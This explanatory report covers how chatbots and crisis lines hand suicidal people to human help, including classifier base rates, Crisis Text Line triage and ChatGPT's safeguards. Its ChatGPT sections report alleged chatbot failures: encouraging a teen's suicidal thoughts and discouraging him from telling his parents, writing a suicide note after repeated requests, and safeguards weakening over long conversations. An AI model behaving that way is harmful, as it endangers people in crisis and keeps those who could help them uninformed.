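# How AI chatbots hand people in crisis over to human help

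## What a handoff consists of

People tell AI chatbots that they are thinking of suicide. Some use general-purpose products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Others use companion chatbots, designed for an ongoing personal relationship, often while playing a character, or wellness apps, which offer emotional or mental-health support without approval as medical devices. A chatbot cannot examine someone or go to their home, so its maker has to decide when and how to bring in a person who can.

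A handoff is the process of moving a person in crisis from a chatbot to human help. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used chatbots during mental health crises, defines such a crisis as a moment when distress overwhelms someone's capacity to cope, often with suicidal thoughts, self-injury or difficulty functioning. The handoff has six steps: recognise the risk, judge its severity, respond, offer a way to reach a person, make the connection, and follow up. A chatbot can complete the first four without the person ever making contact with a human.

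### How many people

About 8.2 million young Americans used chatbots for mental health advice in 2025, and 63% of them had told nobody about it, according to *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the US research institute RAND. These figures cover every kind of mental health question, not only crises.

The best-known estimate for suicide comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* applied this share to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives 1.2 million people a week. Bentley et al. (2026) give the same number in *JMIR AI*. OpenAI separately estimated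 that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, a looser criterion.

To get these numbers, OpenAI's staff defined such conversations in detail, asked outside clinicians to review the definitions, and looked for matches in users' real conversations. The company called the result an initial analysis and warned that it might change significantly.

The main difficulty is that at-risk users are rare, as a footnote to the post explains. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,500 of a million weekly users show signs of risk, and that OpenAI looks for them with a classifier, a program that scores a message or conversation for those signs. If the classifier's sensitivity (the share of at-risk cases it flags) is 90%, it catches 1,350 people and misses 150, the false negatives. If its specificity (the share of other cases it leaves unflagged) is 99%, it also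 flags 1% of the remaining 998,500 users, producing 9,985 false positives. Only about 12% of the flagged people are at risk, a share known as the positive predictive value. Counting flags would therefore give a prevalence of 1.1% instead of 0.15%. A higher threshold (the score above which the classifier's output triggers an action) would reduce false positives but miss more people who need help.

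OpenAI's post gives no error rates for its detection system, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 0.15% is too high or too low, or by how much. The company's next user count, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), was more than 900 million a week, with no new percentage. If the share were still 0.15%, that would be about 1.35 million people. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (April 2026) still extrapolated from the 0.15%, but cautioned that ChatGPT's falling share of chatbot users makes it riskier to generalise from ChatGPT to other chatbots.

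### From a wish to be dead to an attempt

Clinicians use the term "suicidal ideation" for thoughts of suicide. It is passive when a person wishes to be dead and active when they think of killing themselves. Later stages are planning, intent, preparation and an attempt. Non-suicidal self-injury means deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die, often to relieve acute emotional pain. It is distinct from suicidal thoughts and behaviour, but the two overlap a good deal. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, lists past self-injury and past suicide attempts as the most reliable indicators of future risk.

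People move along this range in both directions, sometimes within a single conversation. Dr Whiteside, a clinician interviewed in Psychiatric Times (2025), describes suicidal thinking as a kind of tunnel vision in which the person desperately wants relief and can hardly feel hope or remember having coped before. The intensity may pass within days or even hours. This is a large part of the case for a fast handoff, and it also means a judgment of someone's risk quickly goes out of date.

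Clinicians make that judgment by asking the person directly. The most prominent tool is the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which gives providers a common vocabulary for severity. The questions in its short screening version go from less to more severe. The clinician first asks whether the person has wished to be dead and whether they have had thoughts of killing themselves. If they have had such thoughts, the clinician asks whether they have considered how, whether they intend to act and whether they have a plan. Finally, the clinician asks about anything they have already done or prepared to do.

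Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR) is simpler, and members of the public can learn it much as they learn CPR. A "gatekeeper", who might be a teacher or a colleague, asks someone whether they are thinking of hurting themselves and have a plan, persuades them to accept help, and refers them to it. While preparing their primer, Saltz and Leibowicz heard the suggestion that chatbots might fill this role, which would be much less demanding than acting as an emergency service.

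Neither tool predicts what a given person will do. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Some people whom clinicians rate as low risk soon act on thoughts they never mentioned. Clinicians still debate how much, if at all, to rely on risk levels. It seems most sensible to use them to decide who needs attention first, while continuing to listen to everyone else.

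### Crisis lines

Most chatbot handoffs point to a crisis line, where trained people answer calls, texts or chats from people in crisis. The national line in the United States is 988, which anyone can call or text for free at any hour. Crisis Text Line works by text message and ranks incoming texters by risk. Samaritans is a charity in the United Kingdom and Ireland whose volunteers listen to callers day and night. In August 2025, ChatGPT referred American users to 988, British users to Samaritans, and people elsewhere to an international directory, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*.

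Crisis line staff may call emergency services when they judge that someone is at imminent risk, meaning that the person may attempt suicide very soon unless someone acts. Sending emergency services to a person with or without their consent is called active rescue. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people who have been through a suicidal crisis avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold, and that active rescue is especially fraught for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. Other people do not know that crisis lines exist.

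### Where each step can fail

A crisis is hardest to recognize when the signs are indirect. A person may write that they are a burden to others or feel cut off from everyone. According to one prominent psychological theory, these two feelings together can lead to a desire for suicide. Signs can also build up over many messages. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a November 2025 assessment by the child-safety nonprofit Common Sense Media, which found that leading chatbots handled explicit statements better than symptoms that emerged gradually. Developers have since worked on this problem, and in May 2026 OpenAI described safety summaries, which give ChatGPT relevant context from earlier conversations.

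Severity is hard to judge even after a system has detected a possible crisis. A chatbot usually has no record of past attempts, which clinicians find the most predictive information. Saltz and Leibowicz also describe a test by McBain and colleagues at RAND, who asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions about suicide. The chatbots behaved fairly consistently on questions that the researchers had rated as very high or very low risk, but inconsistently on those in between, where good judgment matters most. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its classifier sometimes underestimated severity, which let content get past its safeguards. Adding human judges creates a problem of volume. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up.

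Four licensed mental health professionals working with Santos and colleagues said a chatbot's response should do five things: acknowledge the risk openly, express concern, encourage the person to seek help, name specific resources, and invite them to keep talking. Saltz and Leibowicz summarise tests of six language models, few of which consistently gave practical support or kept the conversation open. If a chatbot shows a number and then stops replying, the person may feel abandoned. Experts do not fully agree on what a good reply looks like. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate ChatGPT's answers as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time.

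A chatbot can respond kindly without telling the person how to reach help. Sentio, an organisation that trains therapists, tested an open-source model that nearly always expressed empathy and urged the user to reach out to someone, but named a specific resource, such as a crisis line, in only 41% of its responses. A specific referral can also fail, for instance if the number works only in another country or connects to a service the person already fears.

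Someone then has to connect the person to human help, and many handoffs probably fail at this step. By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. Stigma, cost, waiting lists and distrust of institutions keep people from getting care, and displaying a phone number doesn't remove these obstacles.

Following up means finding out whether the person reached anyone and how they are now. A chatbot's maker normally has no way to learn what happened on a call to an outside line. The person may return in a new conversation that begins as if nothing had happened. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was researching this gap. Clinicians do a fuller version of this step, called safety planning, in which they and the patient write down warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and ways to make the surroundings safer. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that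 telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan.

### Five kinds of handoff

Handoffs differ mainly in who has to act for contact to happen.

| Kind | Who makes the contact | Who learns of the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cold referral | The person in crisis, using a number or link | Nobody, unless the person gets in touch |
| Warm handoff | The first helper, who stays until the second has taken over | The second helper |
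| Alert to a chosen contact | A friend or relative, after a message from the company | The friend or relative |
| Takeover by company staff | An employee, who enters the conversation | The company's staff |
| Call to emergency services | Company or crisis-line staff | Police or medical responders |

Cold referral is the usual practice. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, ChatGPT shows local crisis resources and, in the most serious cases, directs people to seek emergency help. Both are cold referrals because the person still has to make the call. The method is inexpensive, works at any scale and leaves the person in control, but it requires the most effort from people when they are least able to act.

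Alerts shift the burden of getting help to somebody else. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that notifies a person the user has chosen. Staff review each alert before it is sent, and it contains no transcript, IT Brief New Zealand reported. ChatGPT has separate alerts for parents. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discussed suicidal thoughts and other dangers on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. It also reports that OpenAI disputed the assessment's findings.

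Companies have been more cautious about intervening themselves. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred cases of suicide or self-harm to the police or connected users directly to human support, although some sent conversations to human reviewers. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy.

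Some evidence from medicine supports the warm handoff. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a 2023 study by Anand and Desai, which found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. But the study reports a correlation from one paediatric clinic with mental health services on the same site, so it is weak evidence about someone alone with a phone at night.

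A chatbot's equivalent might be to open a line to a counsellor inside the conversation, pass on whatever the person agrees to share, and keep replying until the counsellor answers. Crisis lines would have to be willing to take these contacts. The chatbot would also need either the person's consent or a very accurate classifier. If it connected people automatically using the hypothetical classifier above, nearly nine in ten of the people sent to counsellors would not be at risk.

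Partnership on AI held a workshop on these questions in New York on 5 and 6 March 2026. More than 50 people attended, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, clinicians, and people who had lived through suicidal crises. According to Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist*, one question was whether chatbots should escalate a conversation beyond giving links to crisis lines. Participants broadly agreed that it was not enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own rubrics, and they wanted shared benchmarks and a trusted third party to hold sensitive data for researchers. They called the warm handoff a core design problem that remains "largely unsolved", but said shared standards could bring quick progress.

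Better engineering would not solve every problem with handoffs. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* (2026), a later analysis that draws on the workshop, lists as unsolved the question of what to do for users who would rather keep talking to the chatbot than to any human.

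## How Crisis Text Line decides whom to answer first

Crisis Text Line, a US nonprofit, began searching typed messages for signs of suicide risk before chatbot makers did. It has done so since 2013, when it started offering free text conversations with trained volunteer counsellors at any hour. Crisis Text Line (2026) counts more than 12 million US conversations since then. On a busy night, more people write in than the counsellors can answer at once, so the organisation uses machine learning to decide who has to wait.

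### From the first message to the queue

Someone who texts the line gets an automated reply and then sends a few messages about what is wrong. Software scores these messages and puts the texter in a queue, with the people who seem most at risk at the top. Counsellors take the next person from the top of the queue. Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* (2026) still allows the organisation to set the order automatically.

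Crisis Text Line tries to identify texters at imminent risk so that it can answer them first. Its *Embracing AI to Save Lives* (2017) sets four conditions for imminent risk: the person wants to die, has a specific plan, has access to the means, and expects to act within 24 hours. More of these texters write in between midnight and 4 a.m. than at any other time.

Crisis Text Line first sorted conversations using a list of 50 words that staff had chosen mostly by instinct. If one of them appeared in the opening messages, the conversation turned orange on the counsellors' screens and moved to the top of the queue. Someone who wrote that they were depressed but not suicidal would move up because the message contained the word "suicidal", but someone who described what they were about to do without using a listed word would not.

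By July 2017 Crisis Text Line had replaced the list with a model that learned from past conversations. Counsellors fill in a survey after each conversation, which includes a judgment of the texter's risk. Engineers took the opening messages of texters whom counsellors had rated high-risk and worked out which words and phrases went with that rating. Their measure was pointwise mutual information (PMI):

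PMI = log [ P(phrase and high risk) / (P(phrase) × P(high risk)) ]

The result is zero when a phrase is unrelated to risk, and positive when the two occur together more often than by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that counsellors rate 3% of all texters high-risk, but 15% of those who use a certain phrase. The ratio in the brackets is then 5, so the phrase counts as evidence of risk.

On a test set of over 45,000 new conversations, the model produced 52% fewer false alarms than the word list, and its miss rate was 13% lower. Crisis Text Line also reported an accuracy of 90.2%, but its *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023) states that 3% of conversations involve imminent risk, so a model that never flagged anyone would be about 97% accurate.

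Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* shows the next version, a set of neural networks, in use in December 2017. The networks were trained on all the conversations that counsellors had tagged "Suicide". Many words and combinations of words were stronger signals than "suicide", which people also use when writing about a friend they have lost. The model still used only the opening messages, so it could not detect a danger that the texter mentioned later.

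In both versions, the model was trained to predict what a counsellor would conclude rather than who would attempt suicide. That seems the right target, since the queue is meant to put first the people a counsellor would most want to reach. But if counsellors tend to overlook some signs of risk, the model will too, and its training data leaves out people who gave up before anyone answered, because nobody rated them.

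Crisis Text Line published figures on the system in several posts, including a step-by-step account (Crisis Text Line, 2020). *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) cites the organisation's later research on a version with two classifiers, one for suicide risk and one for ongoing self-harm.

| Date | Source | Detection | Waiting time |
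| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2017 | Crisis Text Line | 90.2% accuracy | Shorter than with the word list |
| After December 2017 | Crisis Text Line | 86% of people at severe imminent risk identified | Able to answer 94% of high-risk texters in under 5 minutes |
| January 2020 | Crisis Text Line | No figure | 25 seconds on average for high-risk texters |
| 2023 | Swaminathan and colleagues | 89% sensitivity | Median for high-risk texters cut from 8 minutes to 3 |

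The two waiting times must describe different periods or groups, because the average cannot be 25 seconds if half of high-risk texters wait three minutes or more. Nancy Lublin, who founded the line, gave another figure in Mack Institute's *This Nonprofit Is Using AI to Power 24/7 Counseling*, recalling that even with the word list, high-risk people got an answer in under two minutes. All of these figures come from Crisis Text Line. They make it likely that ranking shortened the wait for people at high risk, but they don't show by how much.

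### What the counsellor asks

Once a counsellor has answered, the model's score matters much less, because counsellors ask every texter about suicide. The organisation made this a rule in early 2019. In an interview carried by Delaware Public Media, Lublin said the best time to ask was between the eighth and the twentieth message. The counsellor first expresses care and then asks a direct question, such as whether the person is thinking about killing themselves. Crisis Text Line says its data showed that asking does not make people more suicidal.

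If the answer is yes, the counsellor asks whether the texter has a plan, whether they have the means to carry it out, and whether they expect to act in the next 24 to 48 hours. The order resembles that of the Columbia scale. If the texter answers yes to all of these questions, the counsellor tries to agree a safety plan with them, which might include putting the means in another room or contacting someone they trust. About 20% of conversations involve some level of suicidal thoughts.

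When that fails, a supervisor, one of the clinical staff who oversee the conversations, decides whether to start an active rescue. Supervisors do so only if they have reason to believe the texter will otherwise go through with the plan. They use the texter's phone number and carrier to find the right local 911 centre, then give it the information responders need. The counsellor keeps texting throughout. This resembles a warm handoff, although the texter may not have agreed to it.

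### How often active rescue happens

In January 2020 Crisis Text Line was starting an active rescue in 0.82% of conversations, or about 28 times a day. The post that gives this figure also implies a lower one of at most 0.4%, because it puts imminent risk at under 1% of conversations and active rescue at 40% of those. The 2023 numbers are more consistent. In 3% of conversations the texter was at imminent risk, and counsellors de-escalated 69% of these texters. The other 31% comes to about 0.9% of all conversations, which matches the organisation's statement that 99% of conversations end without an active rescue.

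A low rate does not show that supervisors pick the right people, or how the people they pick feel about it. *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* (2026) offers indirect evidence about those feelings from interviews with 39 young Americans who had had suicidal thoughts, some of whom had never used a text line. Interviewees gave anonymity as one reason to use such a service, and the prospect of losing it partway through a conversation made them feel vulnerable.

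Texters are less anonymous than they may assume. Under its privacy policy, Crisis Text Line may automatically receive their phone number, mobile carrier and IP address, and it may pass identifying details to emergency services to prevent death or serious injury. But saying "I'm feeling suicidal" does not necessarily lead to a call to emergency services, according to the policy. A chatbot that refers people to the line could usefully tell them both things. People who avoid crisis lines for fear of the police might try one if they knew that about 99 in 100 conversations end without a call to 911.

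### Why a ranking error costs less

Many services answer messages in the order they arrive, so an urgent message can wait behind less urgent ones. If 20 people are waiting, a counsellor comes free every minute, and the last person in the queue is at imminent risk, that person waits 20 minutes. If a model flags that person and two others to be answered first, the wait is three minutes at most.

If the model flags only the two others, the person at the back still waits 20 minutes, the same as with no model, because the other two were already ahead. A missed person waits longer only when someone behind them is flagged and overtakes them, and each person who does so adds one minute. A false alarm also adds one minute for everyone it pushes back. Whatever the model's score, a human eventually asks the person about suicide. But if a chatbot's maker uses a classifier to decide whether to offer help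 at all, a missed person may never be asked.

This makes even an imperfect model useful. Xu, Xu and colleagues developed one in Hong Kong, described in *Detecting suicide risk using knowledge-aware natural language processing and counseling service data* (2021). Swaminathan and colleagues report that it had a precision (positive predictive value) of 0.649 and a recall (sensitivity) of 0.870 for crisis cases, and 0.984 and 0.942 for other cases. These figures imply that about 11% of the cases were crises.

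Out of 1,000 people, about 110 would be in crisis. The model would flag 96 of them and miss 14, and it would also flag 52 people who were not in crisis. If a service answered the 148 flagged people first, its first 148 conversations would include 96 people in crisis, compared with about 16 if it answered people in order of arrival.

Swaminathan and colleagues built a similar system for Cerebral, a US telehealth company whose patients can message their clinicians. A list of 275 words and phrases filters the messages, and a statistical model scores those that remain. To set the threshold, the researchers asked six people, including clinicians and business leaders, how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis. After a discussion, the group settled on 20. In a well-calibrated model, this means flagging any message with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8%) of being a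 crisis. The researchers used a lower threshold of 1%.

The researchers tested the system on the 102,471 messages that patients sent in October 2022, of which 0.55% were crisis messages. It caught 97.5% of the crisis messages, and about a third of its flags were false alarms. Crisis specialists typically took 8 to 13 minutes to look at a flagged message, depending on the day. Before the system existed, responses took more than nine hours on average.

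The study had no control group, so something else may have contributed to the improvement. The 97.5% could also be too high, because the researchers assumed that an unflagged message was harmless unless staff later recorded it as a crisis. But staff continued to review unflagged messages, so when the system missed a crisis, the response was delayed rather than never sent.

A service can also ask people about their risk before they join the queue. The Quebec platform described in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* asks people at risk whether they are planning to attempt suicide in the coming minutes or hours. Those who say yes get immediate priority, and those who say no or are unsure fill in a questionnaire about their suicidal thoughts. This gives the service better information than guessing from someone's wording, but only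 if people are willing to answer, and each extra question may put some of them off.

### When there are not enough counsellors

Some people leave before a counsellor answers, so a low place in the queue can mean they never get a conversation. *Using Discrete-Event Simulation to Model Web-Based Crisis Counseling Service Operation* (2024), which simulates Hong Kong's text service Open Up, accounts for these users.

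In 2020 the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, which became 988 in July 2022, responded to only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts, Swaminathan and colleagues report. When so many messages go unanswered, the order of the queue largely determines who gets help.

The 988 Lifeline has improved a great deal. *Performance Metrics* from SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees the lifeline, show that counsellors answered 89% of calls, 92% of chats and nearly all texts in March 2024. GAO's *Capacity and Federal Assessment of the 988 Lifeline* (2026), an audit for Congress, covers July 2022 to September 2025.

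| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in monthly volume | 87% | 260% | 23% |
| Answer rate | Rose from 83% to 90% | Between 82% and 100% | Between 70% and 99% |
| Average wait, by month | 31 to 39 seconds | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |
| Average conversation, September 2025 | 14 minutes | 53 minutes | 30 minutes |

Someone typing to a chatbot may well prefer texting to calling, but texting has the least predictable wait. Text conversations last nearly four times as long as calls, which keeps counsellors from taking new ones, and some states do not staff their text and chat services around the clock. Calls can also go unanswered, and in September 2025 the answer rate ranged from about 57% in one state to 100% in others.

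988 received 15% more calls, texts and chats in March 2026 than a year earlier, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows*. Federal officials told GAO that advertising campaigns, seasonal patterns and improvements such as a shorter survey before chats had contributed to the growth up to September 2025. State officials also cited natural disasters, high-profile suicides and public health emergencies. GAO doesn't list chatbots among the reasons, but a rise in referrals from them could easily go unnoticed because the main measures of 988's capacity (volume, answer rate and waiting time) don't show where people found the number.

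Even a small share of chatbot users could noticeably increase the number of contacts crisis lines receive. 988 received about 673,000 contacts in September 2025, or roughly 157,000 a week. If one in twenty of the estimated 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT each week contacted 988, that would add 60,000 contacts a week, an increase of 38%. The true effect would be smaller, since the 1.2 million live all over the world and some would have contacted the line anyway. Still, companies have a reason to warn crisis lines before improving their referrals.

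### What happens to people who get through

Most callers say the Lifeline helped them. The largest recent study of their views, Gould and colleagues' *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (2025), drew on interviews with 437 adults who had called between April 2020 and August 2021 and whom counsellors had assessed as suicidal (Psychiatric News, *Majority of Callers Say 988 Lifeline Saved Their Lives*, 2025). The interviews took place about two weeks after the call.

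Over half of the callers said they had been at least somewhat likely to act on their suicidal thoughts when they called. Nearly 72% said the call had helped a lot and another 26% said it had helped a little, according to Maryland Foundation for Psychiatry's *Most Callers Say 988 Suicide And Crisis Lifeline Saved Their Lives*. About 59% had not thought about killing themselves since the call. Callers who rated their counsellor's behaviour more highly were less likely to have had suicidal thoughts again, Psychiatric News reported.

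The study had no comparison group, and suicidal feelings often fade on their own, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the call. It also left out anyone who had died or did not want to be interviewed. It covered only phone calls, and texting may work differently.

Randomised trials would give stronger evidence, but researchers can hardly deny suicidal callers help to create a control group. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (2020), a systematic review, found only two such trials, one of which compared four suicide prevention programmes for callers. It also covers an earlier study by Gould and colleagues, in which 41.9% of 654 callers followed through on a referral to health care. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (2026) reviewed nine studies of phone lines in several countries. All nine found less suicidal distress after the call,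 though they measured it in different ways.

*Young adult suicide rate down 11% over 2.5 years* (Shastri, 2026) reports on a *JAMA* study that used national statistics to compare suicides among young Americans after 988 launched with the number researchers had projected. Nearly 4,400 fewer young people died by suicide than projected between July 2022 and December 2024. The timing is consistent with 988 preventing suicides, but other things also changed in those years, and the result depends on the projection. There is fairly good evidence that callers feel better afterwards, but only suggestive evidence that the line prevents deaths.

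### The dispute over Loris

Triage models need many past conversations to learn from. In January 2022, Crisis Text Line's *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* said that data from over 200 million messages informed its triage algorithm. At the time, the organisation was defending its decision to share anonymised crisis conversations with Loris.ai, a for-profit company it had founded that helped businesses calm tense conversations with customers.

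Politico made the arrangement widely known on 28 January 2022. Crisis Text Line replied that it had removed names, addresses and other identifying details, and quoted praise from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group. EPIC (2022) objected that its praise concerned data-sharing for academic research and rested on a discussion, not a technical review. In its view, no amount of anonymising could justify making money from people's most vulnerable moments. It also pointed out that in 2016 Crisis Text Line had promised "no commercial use" of the data.

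On 31 January, Crisis Text Line announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) that it had ended the data-sharing. Danah Boyd, a founding board member, wrote in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) that the board had concluded "we were wrong to share texter data". Trujillo, the current chief executive, maintains in *Response From Crisis Text Line* (2025) that Loris accessed no data after early 2020 and that the nonprofit never gained financially.

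Consent was the harder problem. Eysenbach (2025) recounts in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* that texters received a link to the terms of service, which Boyd admitted knowing nobody would read. Eysenbach accepts that researchers may sometimes use anonymised data without explicit consent if an independent ethics board reviews the work. He suggests that Crisis Text Line's main mistake was to promise never to share data commercially and then assume that people who had accepted academic research would also accept commercial sharing.

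That distinction is difficult to apply to chatbots, because most of their makers are businesses that store users' conversations from the start. Crisis Text Line's April 2026 policy still allows it to share non-identifiable data with third parties for any reason. Texters can ask the line to erase their conversations by sending the word DELETE, but it cannot take back anonymised data it has already shared.

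## ChatGPT: automated detection, human review and alerts to a trusted contact

When Crisis Text Line's software flags a texter, a counsellor answers that texter sooner. ChatGPT has no counsellors, so OpenAI has to decide what a flag should trigger: a more careful reply, a helpline number, a review by its staff, or a message to someone the user knows. In August 2025, its published approach to suicide and self-harm included only careful replies and helpline numbers. OpenAI has since added staff review and messages to someone the user knows, first for teenagers and then for adults. Two deaths in early 2025 suggest what the older system lacked, although one account comes from a lawsuit that OpenAI is contesting.

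### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. In *Raine v. OpenAI* they allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling his parents about them. *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law, one of the two organisations representing the family, adds the allegation that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide. According to Jackson's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* (2025), Adam also allegedly told ChatGPT about earlier suicide attempts, and it thanked him for his trust.

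In their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the Raines also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, with more than 50% confidence for 181 of them and more than 90% for 23. They allege that OpenAI never ended a conversation, told his parents or brought in a human. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the related allegation that OpenAI could block such conversations, as it did with requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to.

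If these numbers are right, a better classifier would not have made much difference. The scores show the software's confidence that a message concerned self-harm, not how likely Adam was to attempt suicide. But even with a threshold of 90%, staff would have had 23 occasions to look at the conversation. The alleged failure was that the flags did not reach anyone who could act on them.

The Raines are suing for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, arguing that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn users of the danger. They also claim that OpenAI "intentionally" weakened its self-harm safeguards before Adam's death, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. OpenAI has denied the allegations, as *ChatGPT users can now choose a trusted contact* (2026) notes. In its November 2025 answer to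 the court, the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides could be right on this point, since a chatbot can repeat a cold referral 100 times without any human learning of the risk.

The case is still at an early stage. On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy grouped it with similar California suits so the courts could handle shared evidence and legal questions together. The group had 12 suits according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), and 13 according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). At a hearing on 24 July, plaintiffs' lawyers expected the total to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. The litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*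 (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Safeguards in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about people who use ChatGPT in a crisis. The company acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that its training should have prevented.

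Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5, then its latest model, gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm than the earlier GPT-4o, according to ABC7 News. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of long conversations it had chosen because they were likely to go wrong.

The second figure is encouraging, since ordinary conversations should be easier to handle. But OpenAI judged the model by its own standard for a good answer, and at a 5% failure rate, a heavy user who had 20 such conversations would encounter one failure on average. The figures also describe a model that is now more than a year old.

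### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had worked in public health policy, died by suicide in February 2025. She had poor sleep, anxiety, depression and physical health problems, and her parents had taken her in and helped her find a therapist and doctors. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that months later her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations with ChatGPT on her laptop. Sophie had mostly used it for everyday tasks such as finding recipes and editing cover letters, but she had also given it a popular prompt from Reddit that made it act as a therapist called Harry.

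When the journalist Laura Reiley's daughter told ChatGPT that she was having suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan. It advised her to see a therapist, make a safety plan and write down emergency contacts, including 988. The reply included most of what clinicians want, but it's unclear whether she ever contacted 988. Her therapist, her parents and her best friend did not know that she was suicidal. Reiley thinks the advice was easy to ignore because so much of it came as bullet points.

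The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs the suicide prevention nonprofit Now Matters Now, read the log for NPR. She thought ChatGPT had answered Sophie's requests without necessarily responding to her state of mind. Whiteside would have started by asking what the suicidal thoughts had been like that day and what had happened just before the first one. She would also have explored why Sophie did not want to tell her therapist. This last criticism seems the most important, because Sophie already had a therapist and the most useful handoff might have been helping her tell that therapist the truth.

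ChatGPT also refused twice to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one when she asked a third time. A safeguard that fails when someone repeats a request is not much use in a crisis. OpenAI told NPR that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses with advice from mental health experts.

Reiley believes that without the chatbot her daughter would probably have confided in someone, and might be alive. This cannot be tested, and Sophie might have told nobody either way. Reiley and her husband chose not to sue. In both their account and the Raines', software registered the danger, but the people who could have helped did not know about it.

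### From the model's reply to a helpline

OpenAI has trained ChatGPT's model to refuse requests for self-harm instructions and to respond supportively. By May 2026, the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on recognising distress and calming conversations down. In August 2025, OpenAI also described classifiers that block answers that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users.

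OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry over context from earlier conversations, don't seem to have made ChatGPT wary in conversations unrelated to suicide, though they easily could have. In OpenAI's internal tests, users showed no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the summaries.

Other software monitors conversations live. OpenAI's tools include classifiers, blocklists and reasoning models, which are language models that work through a case before judging it. Trained staff then assess flagged conversations in context. OpenAI describes this process mostly in relation to violence. For suicide and self-harm, it describes staff review in connection with alerts to parents and trusted contacts. For an adult without a trusted contact, the response seems to be limited to what appears on the screen.

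ChatGPT may show a crisis banner, a panel of crisis-line contacts displayed separately from the model's own words. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, the banner may read "Help is available" or "Just checking in". The user's messages can trigger it, as can the pages they visit in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. OpenAI works with ThroughLine, an organisation that provides helpline listings, to choose services for the user's location. The user can contact a service with one click.

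This saves people the effort of finding and dialling a number, but they still have to explain their situation again to a counsellor. OpenAI does not share conversations with crisis lines, and counsellors cannot see a user's account.

The separation protects people's privacy, and many users would want to keep it. But OpenAI could offer to write a short summary for the user to check and send to the counsellor, so that users would have less to repeat and nothing would be shared against their wishes. The help page advises people who find a line busy to keep trying, or to switch to text or chat. This is reasonable, though 988's text service has at times had the longest waits.

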